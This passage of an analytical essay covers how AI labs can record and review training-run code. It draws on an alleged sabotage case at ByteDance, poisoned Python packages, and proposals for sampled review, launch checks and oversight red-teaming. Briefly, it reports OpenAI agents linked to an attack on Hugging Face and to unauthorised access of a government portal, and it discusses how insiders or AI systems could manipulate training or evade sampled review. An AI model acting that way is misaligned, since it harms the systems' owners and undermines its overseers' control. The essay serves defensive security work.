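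In October 2026 Tian gave his account on a podcast, and a group of former colleagues circulated a written statement in reply. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article from another Chinese outlet, compares the two with ByteDance's notices. Tian admits he stopped or froze another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days, because that intern had been shutting down other people's jobs. He denies planting a virus or touching anyone else's experiments. The former colleagues say the interference began in March 2024, lasted four to five months and affected two projects: LlamaGen, which generated images and used fewer than 100 GPUs, and later Goku, a much larger video-generation project. They allege he altered PyTorch's installed files on the training cluster and used checkpoints to regain access to machines.

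No court is known to have ruled on the former colleagues' claims. 凤凰网科技 looked up three people who signed the statement and found that two were joint first authors on Goku. The statement therefore probably comes from people who were there, but they are also the people who say he harmed them.

### How the colleagues say they found it

The former colleagues describe months of failures that looked like ordinary bugs. At first, Goku's training broke down every day or two. Later, it could hardly run for two or three hours. Then the loss, the measure of the model's error, began to jump. Teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs around the clock. They say Tian was in the debugging group chat and attended some meetings, so he knew what they planned to check next.

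On the morning of 30 July 2024, a team member found strange code in PyTorch's data-loading files in one machine's Docker environment. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code, and the team set the matter aside. The next day another colleague found suspicious scripts in Tian's personal directory, and the team spent the day comparing them with the failures of the previous months.

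If this account is right, a manifest would have saved the team a lot of time. The altered file was PyTorch's distributed sampler, which divides the training data among ranks. Every rank loads that file when it imports PyTorch, so its digest would have been in every manifest. The installed PyTorch package includes a list of its files' SHA-256 digests, and a script could have checked a manifest against that list in seconds. The list should come from a clean copy of the package, because anyone who can alter the installed files can also alter the installed list.

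Comparing the file across ranks would have revealed the change only if some machines still had the original. Modification times would not have helped, because the colleagues say an installation script restored them on the altered files. An image digest would have looked normal, because the changes were made on the machines after the image was built.

A mismatch alone wouldn't have proved sabotage, because researchers often edit an installed library to print a value or test a fix and then forget about it. But the team was already looking for a cause, and a short list of altered files would have been a much better place to start than hardware, data and hyperparameters all at once.

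### Which record for which question?

The "record" column in this table is inference. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that ByteDance kept any of these records apart from the login records.

| Question | What people have said | Record that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did it start? | Tian: about ten days in all. ByteDance: June. Former colleagues: March | Manifests from every run, searched for the first altered digest | Interference that changed no loaded file |
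| Which projects were affected? | Tian: one intern's experiments. ByteDance: one research project. Former colleagues: LlamaGen and Goku | The same manifests, grouped by project | Whether the altered code changed the results |
| Who changed the PyTorch files? | Former colleagues: Tian, based on logins and scripts | A kernel log of writes to those files, stored off the machine | Who was using the account |
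| Who stopped the jobs? | Tian admits stopping or freezing one intern's programs | A kernel log of signals, the messages that tell a process to stop | Why |
| Did loading a checkpoint run code? | Former colleagues say so, and Tian denies any virus | The `pickle.find_class` event and the kernel's record of new programs | Who put the instructions in the file |

The manifests would show whether this lasted ten days or five months, which is the most important dispute. But the lab would have to have kept them from the beginning, before anyone had a reason to look.

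These records would be least useful if Tian's own version is true. If he only stopped another person's program from outside, the affected process loaded no unusual code, and its manifest would look normal. The import log would end when the process did. The scheduler might record that a signal had killed the process, but not who sent it. Linux's audit system could identify the sender if an administrator had added a rule to log such signals. It also records the account a person first logged in with, even if they later switch to administrator rights.

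The colleagues allege that the installation script used administrator rights to replace the PyTorch files. Someone with those rights could also edit local logs or replace the `sitecustomize.py` that installs the audit hook, so only entries already sent to a collector would be good evidence. It would also have been better to hide the security team's checks from some of the people debugging the runs.

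The colleagues also allege that in March someone altered the weights of a pretrained text model that LlamaGen used. LlamaGen's author fixed the problem by downloading the weights again, but nobody worked out the cause at the time. An import log or manifest would not show such a change, because the ranks ran the right code with altered weights. A digest of the weights would show it. The author had downloaded them from Hugging Face, which publishes a SHA-256 digest for each large file, so a mismatch in March could have started the investigation four months earlier.

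### A deletion that took 17 hours to notice

A second case from Beijing has a final verdict. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), an engineer surnamed Wang logged in to a server cluster on 3 September 2024, weeks after his company had told his department that it would lose access and should move its files elsewhere. His old account still worked, and he started a command that deleted the files of the company's AI games department, then went home. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, when 89 terabytes were gone, including training material and the department's own models.

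Wang argued that he thought the data were no longer needed. Prosecutors found messages in which he agreed to run another person's model on the company's hardware, and concluded that he wanted the space. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the verdict.

A record of Python code would not have helped here, because a system command deleted the files. A log of commands would have identified the account at once, but the company's main problem was that the files were gone. Closing the old account on the day of the move would have prevented the loss.

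### A poisoned package

When a package has been poisoned, the lab usually learns from an outside source which release was malicious. It then has to work out which of its runs used that release.

The PyTorch team's announcement *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain* describes a well-known example from machine learning. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux with pip received a malicious package called `torchtriton` in place of the real dependency of that name. It collected sensitive data from their machines and uploaded it. The team learned about it on 30 December, removed the dependency and told users to uninstall the package.

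The malicious program ran only if something imported the `triton` module, which PyTorch did not do by default. A machine could therefore have the package installed for days without running the program. The PyTorch team gave users a command that checked whether the malicious file was in their Python environment. The command could not show whether the file had run, so people who found it had to assume that it had.

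Suppose a lab had built an image on 27 December and used it for 400 runs, of which 12 imported `triton`. A list of installed packages would leave all 400 runs to investigate, but an import log would narrow them to 12. The lab should then check the network logs for those 12 runs and replace every password and key that their processes could have read.

The search is simple if the lab saves a database row for each file that a process loaded and has a table of the files in each release of the package, with their digests.

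```sql
SELECT l.run_id, MIN(l.loaded_at) AS first_load
FROM loads AS l
JOIN release_files AS r ON r.sha256 = l.source_sha256
WHERE r.package = 'torchtriton'
  AND r.version = :bad_version
  AND r.only_in_this_version
  AND l.loaded_at >= '2022-12-25'
  AND l.loaded_at < :last_copy_removed
GROUP BY l.run_id
ORDER BY first_load;
```

The query uses digests because a module's path normally doesn't include the package's version. The condition `only_in_this_version` excludes files that are identical in a clean release. Without it, the query would return many unaffected runs, since thousands of packages contain the same empty `__init__.py`.

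pip compiles packages as it installs them, so the digest of the bytecode that a rank read won't match anything in the published release. The `loads` table therefore needs the source digests from the manifest.

The search has to cover runs up to the day the lab deleted its last copy of the bad release. The package index removed the release on 30 December, but that didn't remove it from images people had already built or from pip's local cache. A run in February that started from the image of 27 December would be just as exposed as one in December.

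### Why a package list only bounds the answer

A list of installed packages gives an upper limit on the number of affected runs, because a run can't import a file that isn't there. The limit holds only if the list covers every place the job could have imported code from, as it was when the job ran. An image's package list omits copies on shared storage and anything a researcher installed after the job started. A list made today also omits package versions that someone has since upgraded or deleted.

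The import log has the opposite weakness. A run that appears in it certainly loaded the file, but other runs may have loaded it without leaving a record, so the log gives only a lower limit. A lab should therefore count a run as exposed if the package was available to it and its log is missing or incomplete. Together, the two sources sort runs into those that loaded the package, those that had it but didn't load it, and those that may or may not have loaded it.

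Sometimes the package list is a better source than a record of imports. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two credential-stealing releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models from many providers, on the Python Package Index. In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program imported one part of the library. Version 1.82.8 also included a `.pth` file, so its code ran whenever Python started in an environment where the package was installed, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

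The query above works well for the first release, but searching an import log for `litellm` would miss most of the runs exposed to the second. Unless the lab uses a C audit hook, which is active before `.pth` files run, it needs to find which Python processes started in an environment that contained version 1.82.8. The scheduler's job list and each environment's package list together give a nearly exact bound on the exposed runs.

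These processes include more than training runs. Researchers also install packages on laptops, in notebooks and on the machines that build images, where few labs would think to log imports. A build machine may hold more valuable keys than any training job.

### How long discovery takes

OpenAI also discovered two incidents after the fact in 2026. A manifest of training code would not have revealed either one, because they involved what AI agents did on other organisations' systems. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to an attack on Hugging Face that had taken place from 11 to 13 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on 16 July. In August, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had accessed an Australian government portal in June.

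| Incident | Began | Found, or linked to its source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | March or June 2024, depending on the account | 30 July 2024 | Up to two months, or four to five |
| Deleted files in Beijing | 3 September 2024 | 17 hours later | 17 hours |
| PyTorch nightly | 25 December 2022 | 30 December 2022 | Five days |
| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | The same day | Hours |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Nine days |
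| Australian government portal | June 2026 | August 2026 | One to three months |

Six incidents are too few for an average, and they probably make discovery look quicker than it is, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody has found. The order still makes sense, since the fastest discoveries involved public packages, which many strangers install and inspect, or damage that stopped people from working. The slowest were the portal access and the interference at ByteDance, which colleagues there say looked like a run of bad luck.

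The dates don't show whether the records were missing or just unread. At ByteDance, the login records that pointed to Tian already existed when the team found the altered file, and colleagues checked them the same day. Until then, they had no reason to look at that machine. A nightly job that compared each run's manifest with the clean package would have given them one, without anyone having to suspect a colleague.

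The delays also set a minimum for how long a lab should keep its records. If it deletes import logs after 30 days, a reviewer who starts work on 30 July has no logs from before the end of June and can't tell whether the interference began in March or June. Manifests for 10,000 runs with matching ranks would take under 10 GB, so the lab can keep them permanently. It should keep the saved source files for as long, so that the reviewer can see how the sampler changed as well as when.

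## Can review after the run replace a check before it?

Researchers want fewer checks before a run because they launch many short runs and edit the code between them. Suppose the researcher in the invented run is testing changes to her loss function on a small model. She spends 20 minutes on an edit and the test run takes 40 minutes, so she can try eight versions in an eight-hour day. If a second engineer must approve each edit and takes two hours to get to it, the researcher can try two or three. She can't get all eight approved at once, because she chooses each edit after seeing the previous result.

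Strict rules can also lead researchers to run code that the check doesn't cover. If a lab's rule covers only the container image, a researcher in a hurry can put her file in a shared directory and add that directory to `PYTHONPATH`. The lab then doesn't know what code ran, even though it did the check.

The alternative is to let her launch what she likes, record it, and have someone review the record later.

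### The case for reviewing afterwards

Dower's argument that a blocked attacker tends to switch to a method that is harder to see applies to hurried colleagues as well as intruders. In PEP 551, he gives administrators a second reason to put recording first. He starts from "assume breach", the security term for expecting that some attacks will succeed and that defenders will find out afterwards. By the time anyone discovers an attack, it is too late to start logging. An approval made before launch also leaves no evidence about code that got round it, such as a module that loaded on the third day of the run.

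This argument is stronger for training runs. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a company that loses the log of a software build can in principle get it back by running the build again. A lab can't recover the record of a training run that way, so if it had to choose between recording a run and approving it, skipping the record would be the omission it couldn't fix later.

Records also deter carelessness and sabotage if each one names the account that launched the run. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. So a named record might make a researcher reread her own edit before she launches the run. It should also discourage an employee with a job to lose from sabotaging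 a colleague. An outsider with a stolen password won't be deterred, because the record will name the password's owner. If an AI agent launches jobs from a researcher's account, the record names a person who may never have seen the code.

### The case for checking first

Some harms are complete within minutes. Copying a terabyte of model weates over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. If someone reads the log the next morning, the lab learns what it lost but can't get it back, and the same is true of private training data.

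The other objection is that nobody may read the log. Dower is enthusiastic about logging, but he writes that logs have no value unless someone reviews and analyses them. He adds that reviewing logs of normal operation takes a lot of effort, and that intruders who want to stay hidden rarely cause errors. At ByteDance, the login records existed for some time before anyone had a reason to open them.

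A missed review is also harder to notice than a missed check before launch. If the engineer who approves launches is on holiday, the run doesn't start, and the researcher complains until somebody finds a substitute. Runs continue as usual when the reviewer is away, so nobody complains. A lab under pressure will therefore tend to neglect reviews first, without deciding to.

Dower's preference for detection is mostly about which actions a running Python process should refuse, so quoting him in favour of dropping launch checks goes beyond what he wrote. For untrusted code, he recommends running Python inside strong isolation or preventing unauthorised code from starting at all. He prefers approving trusted code in advance, for example with signatures, to scanning unknown code for problems.

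### Which harms can a lab undo?

Each side is right about some harms, so it helps to sort them by what it takes to undo them.

| Harm | What undoing it takes | When the control has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A wasted run | Running it again | Afterwards, if the run was cheap |
| A wrong conclusion from a run | Finding every decision that relied on it | Before anyone relies on the result |
| A corrupted checkpoint | Finding and retraining everything built on it | Before another run or a release uses it |
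| Deleted or altered shared files | A backup | Before the run, by withholding write access |
| Leaked passwords and keys | Replacing them, though someone may already have used them | Before the run, by keeping them out of its reach |
| Leaked weights or private data | Nothing | Before the run, by closing the way out |

If the harm is a wasted run, the run's size determines whether review afterwards is enough. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the researcher's 40-minute test on eight GPUs costs about $11, while a three-week run on 1,024 GPUs costs about $1 million. The two-hour wait for approval cuts her experiments by two thirds but would lengthen the big run by only 0.4 per cent. The big run therefore clearly warrants a check before launch, but review afterwards is probably enough for the small test.

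The second harm is easy to overlook because it leaves no damaged file. If a bug in the edited loss function makes a good idea look bad, the team drops the idea. Someone who finds the bug two months later has to work out which plans changed because of it.

A corrupted checkpoint does more damage over time because people build on it. If researchers start three new runs a week from each checkpoint, including the new ones, the bad checkpoint has three descendants after one week and 255 after four. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a case where nobody had kept track of the models trained on a data set. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a data set of five billion image-text pairs. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible, but no software linked the data set to those models, so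 nobody could automate the search for them.

The problem is smaller inside one lab, though a checkpoint can still have several parents because some models are averages of others. A distilled model learns from a teacher's outputs without loading the teacher's weights. If the lab keeps a table with one row for each parent-child pair, counting teachers as parents, a short query finds every descendant of a bad run.

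```sql
WITH RECURSIVE affected(digest) AS (
  SELECT digest FROM checkpoints WHERE run_id = :bad_run
  UNION
  SELECT p.child
  FROM parents AS p
  JOIN affected AS a ON p.parent = a.digest
)
SELECT digest FROM affected;
```

If a lab suspects that a checkpoint is bad but has no record of the code that ran, it has to either throw away a checkpoint that may be fine or keep one that may be bad. So review can wait until after the run launches, but it should finish before another run starts from the checkpoint.

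Reviewing the code after a run doesn't help once the weights have leaked, and reviewing it beforehand isn't a strong protection either, because any reviewer misses things. Limiting what the run can reach is a better way to prevent leaks. If the job can't connect to anything outside the cluster, hostile code can read the weights but can't send them out. This limit also adds almost no work per edit for the researcher, because it doesn't depend on what she changed.

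### How likely is a review to catch a bad change?

Suppose reviewers pick 5 per cent of runs at random, and notice a bad change 60 per cent of the time when they look at a run that contains it. These numbers are illustrative. For any one run, the chance of a catch is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. The chance that the change slips through *n* runs in a row is 0.97ⁿ, so the chance that somebody catches it at least once is

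1 − 0.97ⁿ

This assumes that each run is independent, both in whether reviewers pick it and in whether they notice the change. Picking runs with a random number generator easily meets the first assumption. The second is doubtful, because a change that fools a reviewer once will probably fool her again. The last column below shows the extreme case, in which 60 per cent of bad changes are obvious to anyone who looks and 40 per cent fool every reviewer every time.

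| Runs that contain the change | Chance of a catch, if reviews are independent | Chance of a catch, if some changes fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 46% | 38% |
| 100 | 95% | 60% |

In the extreme case, the chance never rises above 60 per cent, however many runs there are. A real lab would fall somewhere between the two columns.

Under either assumption, sampling works much better against harms that repeat. An accidental bug in a researcher's checkout goes into every run she launches until she fixes it, so reviewers get many chances to catch it over a few weeks of work. Stealing weights takes only one run, so 3 per cent is hardly a control against it.

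The reviewers' choice of runs also has to be hard to predict. If they only look at runs on more than 100 GPUs, an insider who knows this can avoid review by using 96.

A lab can measure the 60 per cent instead of guessing it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation tests whether its oversight would catch an AI system directed to subvert its research. A lab could test human reviewers the same way, by planting 50 harmless changes that resemble real sabotage and counting how many the reviewers report. If they report 30, the true rate is probably between 46 and 74 per cent, which is imprecise but much better than having no estimate.

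### Reading only what changed

The 5 per cent in the calculation comes from the effort of reading code. Manifests can greatly reduce that effort, because somebody has already approved most of the code in any run.

Suppose a lab does 2,000 runs a week and each loads 3,000 modules, which makes six million manifest entries. A script removes every entry whose digest matches a file in a reviewed commit or an approved package. It then removes duplicates, since a researcher's eight runs in a day mostly share the same edited files. If 1,200 different files remain and each differs from its approved version by 20 lines, reviewers have to read 24,000 lines, which takes 60 hours at 400 lines an hour.

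Reviewing a 5 per cent sample of runs means 100 reviews a week, which takes 50 hours at half an hour each, including the time needed to work out what the run was for. For roughly the same effort, the lab can read every changed line once, which raises the chance of catching a change that appears in a single run from 3 per cent to 60 per cent.

Once a reviewer has passed a file, the script removes it from every later list. A bad change that she missed is not reviewed again, so the chance of catching any bad change stays at 60 per cent even if it appears in 100 runs, whereas random sampling might have reached 95 per cent. The lab can recover some of the difference by returning a random few of the passed files to the list each week for a different person to read.

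Settings, environment variables and the digests of starting checkpoints need approved lists of their own, since each can change what approved files do.

### When AI wrote the approved code

The comparison is only as reliable as the approval behind it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are the right measure of a reviewer's workload because reviewers have to read them.

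The 80 per cent figure covers merged code but not uncommitted edits in a researcher's checkout, so it doesn't measure the share of AI-written code in a training run. It does make "approved" a weaker assurance, because if people merge code faster than they can read it, the script will remove code that no person has understood from the reviewers' list. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't keep pace with Claude.

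Evidence from other organisations suggests that this happens. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The company reached the target after ten months. Each reviewer then had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the remaining human review was increasingly approval without comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members, possibly because they took on easier tasks.

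At the company that He and colleagues studied, fixes after merging and the rate of reversed changes stayed flat even though people read less of the code. This finding is the strongest challenge to the case for human review. But people only fix or reverse changes whose faults they notice, so a subtle error in a loss function or a deliberate back door could leave both measures unchanged.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that keeping a human reviewer for AI-written code loses both the AI's speed and the quality of real review, because people under time pressure approve changes without reading them. It recommends that an independent AI agent review each change, with humans stepping in when the agent is unsure or the change exceeds a set risk threshold.

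For a training lab, this weakens the conflict between speed and prevention, since an agent could read a 20-line edit while the scheduler finds free machines. It is uncertain how much the agent would catch. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. A one-in-three chance on every run is about eleven times better than 3 per cent. However, those were accidental bugs in a web product, and somebody who wants to hide a change can test it against the same reviewer first. If one model writes the code and a closely related model reviews it, they may also share blind spots, the problem covered in the last column of the table.

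An eightfold rise in volume would increase the work of the people who review training runs just as much. If the number of changed lines rose from 24,000 to 192,000 a week, reading them would take 480 hours a week, or twelve people working full time.

Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding instead of their code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, such as a new training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. Somebody in the group must understand each important part, though nobody has to know everything. If the group fails, it has to pause work on that piece, and on any release that depends on it, until it passes. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release and have to withdraw what it had already released. The proposal still needs a trial at a lab, and good explainers might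 do better than careful programmers. But it's one of the few designs for review after the fact in which a bad result stops work or a release.

### How Google ties the check to access

Google has for years combined checks before a job runs with review afterward. Its *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check made in Borg, the system that assigns Google's jobs to machines. When someone submits a job, Borg calls a service that checks whether the job meets a written policy. If it does, Borg starts the job and gives it a certificate, which the job uses to prove its identity to other services. If it doesn't, Borg won't start the job, even if the person who submitted it has permission to launch jobs.

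The policy belongs to the identity a job runs under, so the same code can face different rules when it runs under different identities. By default, a policy has three requirements. Google must be able to trace the container image back to readable source code, the code must come from the main repository, which generally means a second engineer has reviewed it, and the job's settings must have gone through the same review. The policy for a service that can't touch sensitive data may include only the first requirement. Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months, including code that was never submitted to the repository.

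That looser policy is almost exactly what the researcher wants. It lets her run unreviewed code as long as Google can find out later what the code was and her job can't reach anything sensitive.

This design would need adapting for the invented run. Google describes the first requirement as applying to the container image, so the signed image would pass even though the run would load the edited `loss.py` and the stray `collate.py` from shared storage. A lab that copied the design would have to put the checkout into the image, or into write-once storage, as part of the launch.

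Developers can override the check in an emergency, but they must submit a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service identity. A separate process checks jobs at least once a day, including those that used the override, and notifies the owners of any that break the current policy. Google's public version of the product logs every use of its override, even if the image would have passed the check, according to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*.

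Researchers could fairly object that Google exempts work like theirs from human review before deployment. Google says such review doesn't suit a few kinds of work, and its first example is the iterative development of machine learning code. It uses "alternative controls" there but doesn't describe them. So the review requirement in the best-documented system of this kind doesn't cover the case in dispute.

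When Google introduced the system, it also tried monitoring alone, logging violations without blocking anything (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025, *How Google Does It*). This let the company start without disrupting its services, but its operations staff ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now usually enforces the policy from the start, after a short trial to check that the rules are right.

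Lees and Chuvakin work for a company that sells this product, and they are writing about services that run for months. An unreviewed service keeps causing trouble until somebody cleans it up, but a 40-minute experiment ends by itself, so their lesson applies better to what the experiment leaves behind, such as checkpoints and shared files.

### Anthropic's goal of central records

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in the version of 19 October 2026, includes a goal called "eyes on everything". By 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, centralised records of all its critical AI development activities. It wants to use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. One stated purpose is to make sure that no insider, attacker or AI model has manipulated its training.

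On paper, this goal answers the complaint that nobody reads the logs, because it includes analysing them. It is less firm than Google's launch rule. Anthropic says that its roadmap goals may change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company's safety policy commits it to pursue the relevant goals once its models reach a threshold for automating research. This is weaker than a commitment to meet them.

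The roadmap also shows how a review can lapse for sensible reasons. Anthropic used to check a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards against its published principles for Claude. It stopped doing this routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews weren't already catching. A recent repeat also found nothing.

That may well have been the right decision, but an empty result means little unless the lab knows how often its reviewers catch real problems. If they looked at 500 items and would spot 60 per cent of the bad ones, finding none would still be consistent with 1 per cent of all the items being bad. A lab that samples training runs will face the same choice after a year in which it finds no problems. It could plant test changes to measure how many its reviewers catch, and so judge how reassuring that result is.

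An older Anthropic goal explicitly allowed review after the fact. Anthropic's *Previous goals* records that the officer in charge of the safety policy could, and usually would, let staff start using a new model internally before its alignment audit was complete. The audit and a second approval had to follow "within a reasonable period of time". Anthropic retired this goal in October. It applied to finished models, but a rule for training code could easily copy the wording, and the deadline would be hard to enforce because "reasonable" is not defined.

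Anthropic has built prototype environments that apply extreme security practices to its main workflows, mostly to measure how much they would reduce productivity. Its October update gives no figures. Until some lab publishes them, both sides will be relying on impressions of how much a strict check slows research.

### When a looser check is defensible

A lab can reasonably let researchers launch unreviewed code if it meets four conditions. All four are necessary because they depend on one another.

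The first is that the run can't cause irreversible harm. It may read its own starting checkpoint and data, but it can't reach other models' weights, write to shared code or open connections outside the cluster. A hosted experiment tracker is an outside connection, so its traffic should pass through a relay that limits how much a job can send. Runs need approval first if they require wider access or exceed some size, perhaps 10,000 GPU-hours, which is $20,000 at the price used above. Most experiments wouldn't need approval.

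If review after the run replaces a check before it, the records have to be complete and stored off the machine, where the job and its user can't change them. If one rank's log in a 1,024-rank job is missing or stops early, the lab should treat the whole run as unreviewed, whatever the other logs contain. This rule also gives researchers a reason to keep the recorder working, since a broken one delays their own checkpoints.

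Each review needs a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Seven days would do for most runs, with an earlier limit if someone wants to build on the checkpoint sooner. The lab should watch the backlog as closely as the findings. If new edits take 60 hours a week to read and the reviewers have 50, the backlog grows by ten hours a week, and after five weeks they are a week behind and missing the deadline. The lab then has to hire reviewers, give them less to review or go back to approving runs before launch. That return should be automatic, because a lab too busy to keep up with reviews is unlikely to choose the slower option.

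Finally, the reviewers need the power to quarantine checkpoints. New checkpoints from unreviewed code go into storage where the researcher can evaluate them, but no other run can load them and nobody can release them until the review is complete. If a reviewer finds a problem later, she uses the table of parents to lock every descendant, and the owners of those runs have to ask her to unlock them. Reviewers shouldn't report to managers whose projects they may have to stop.
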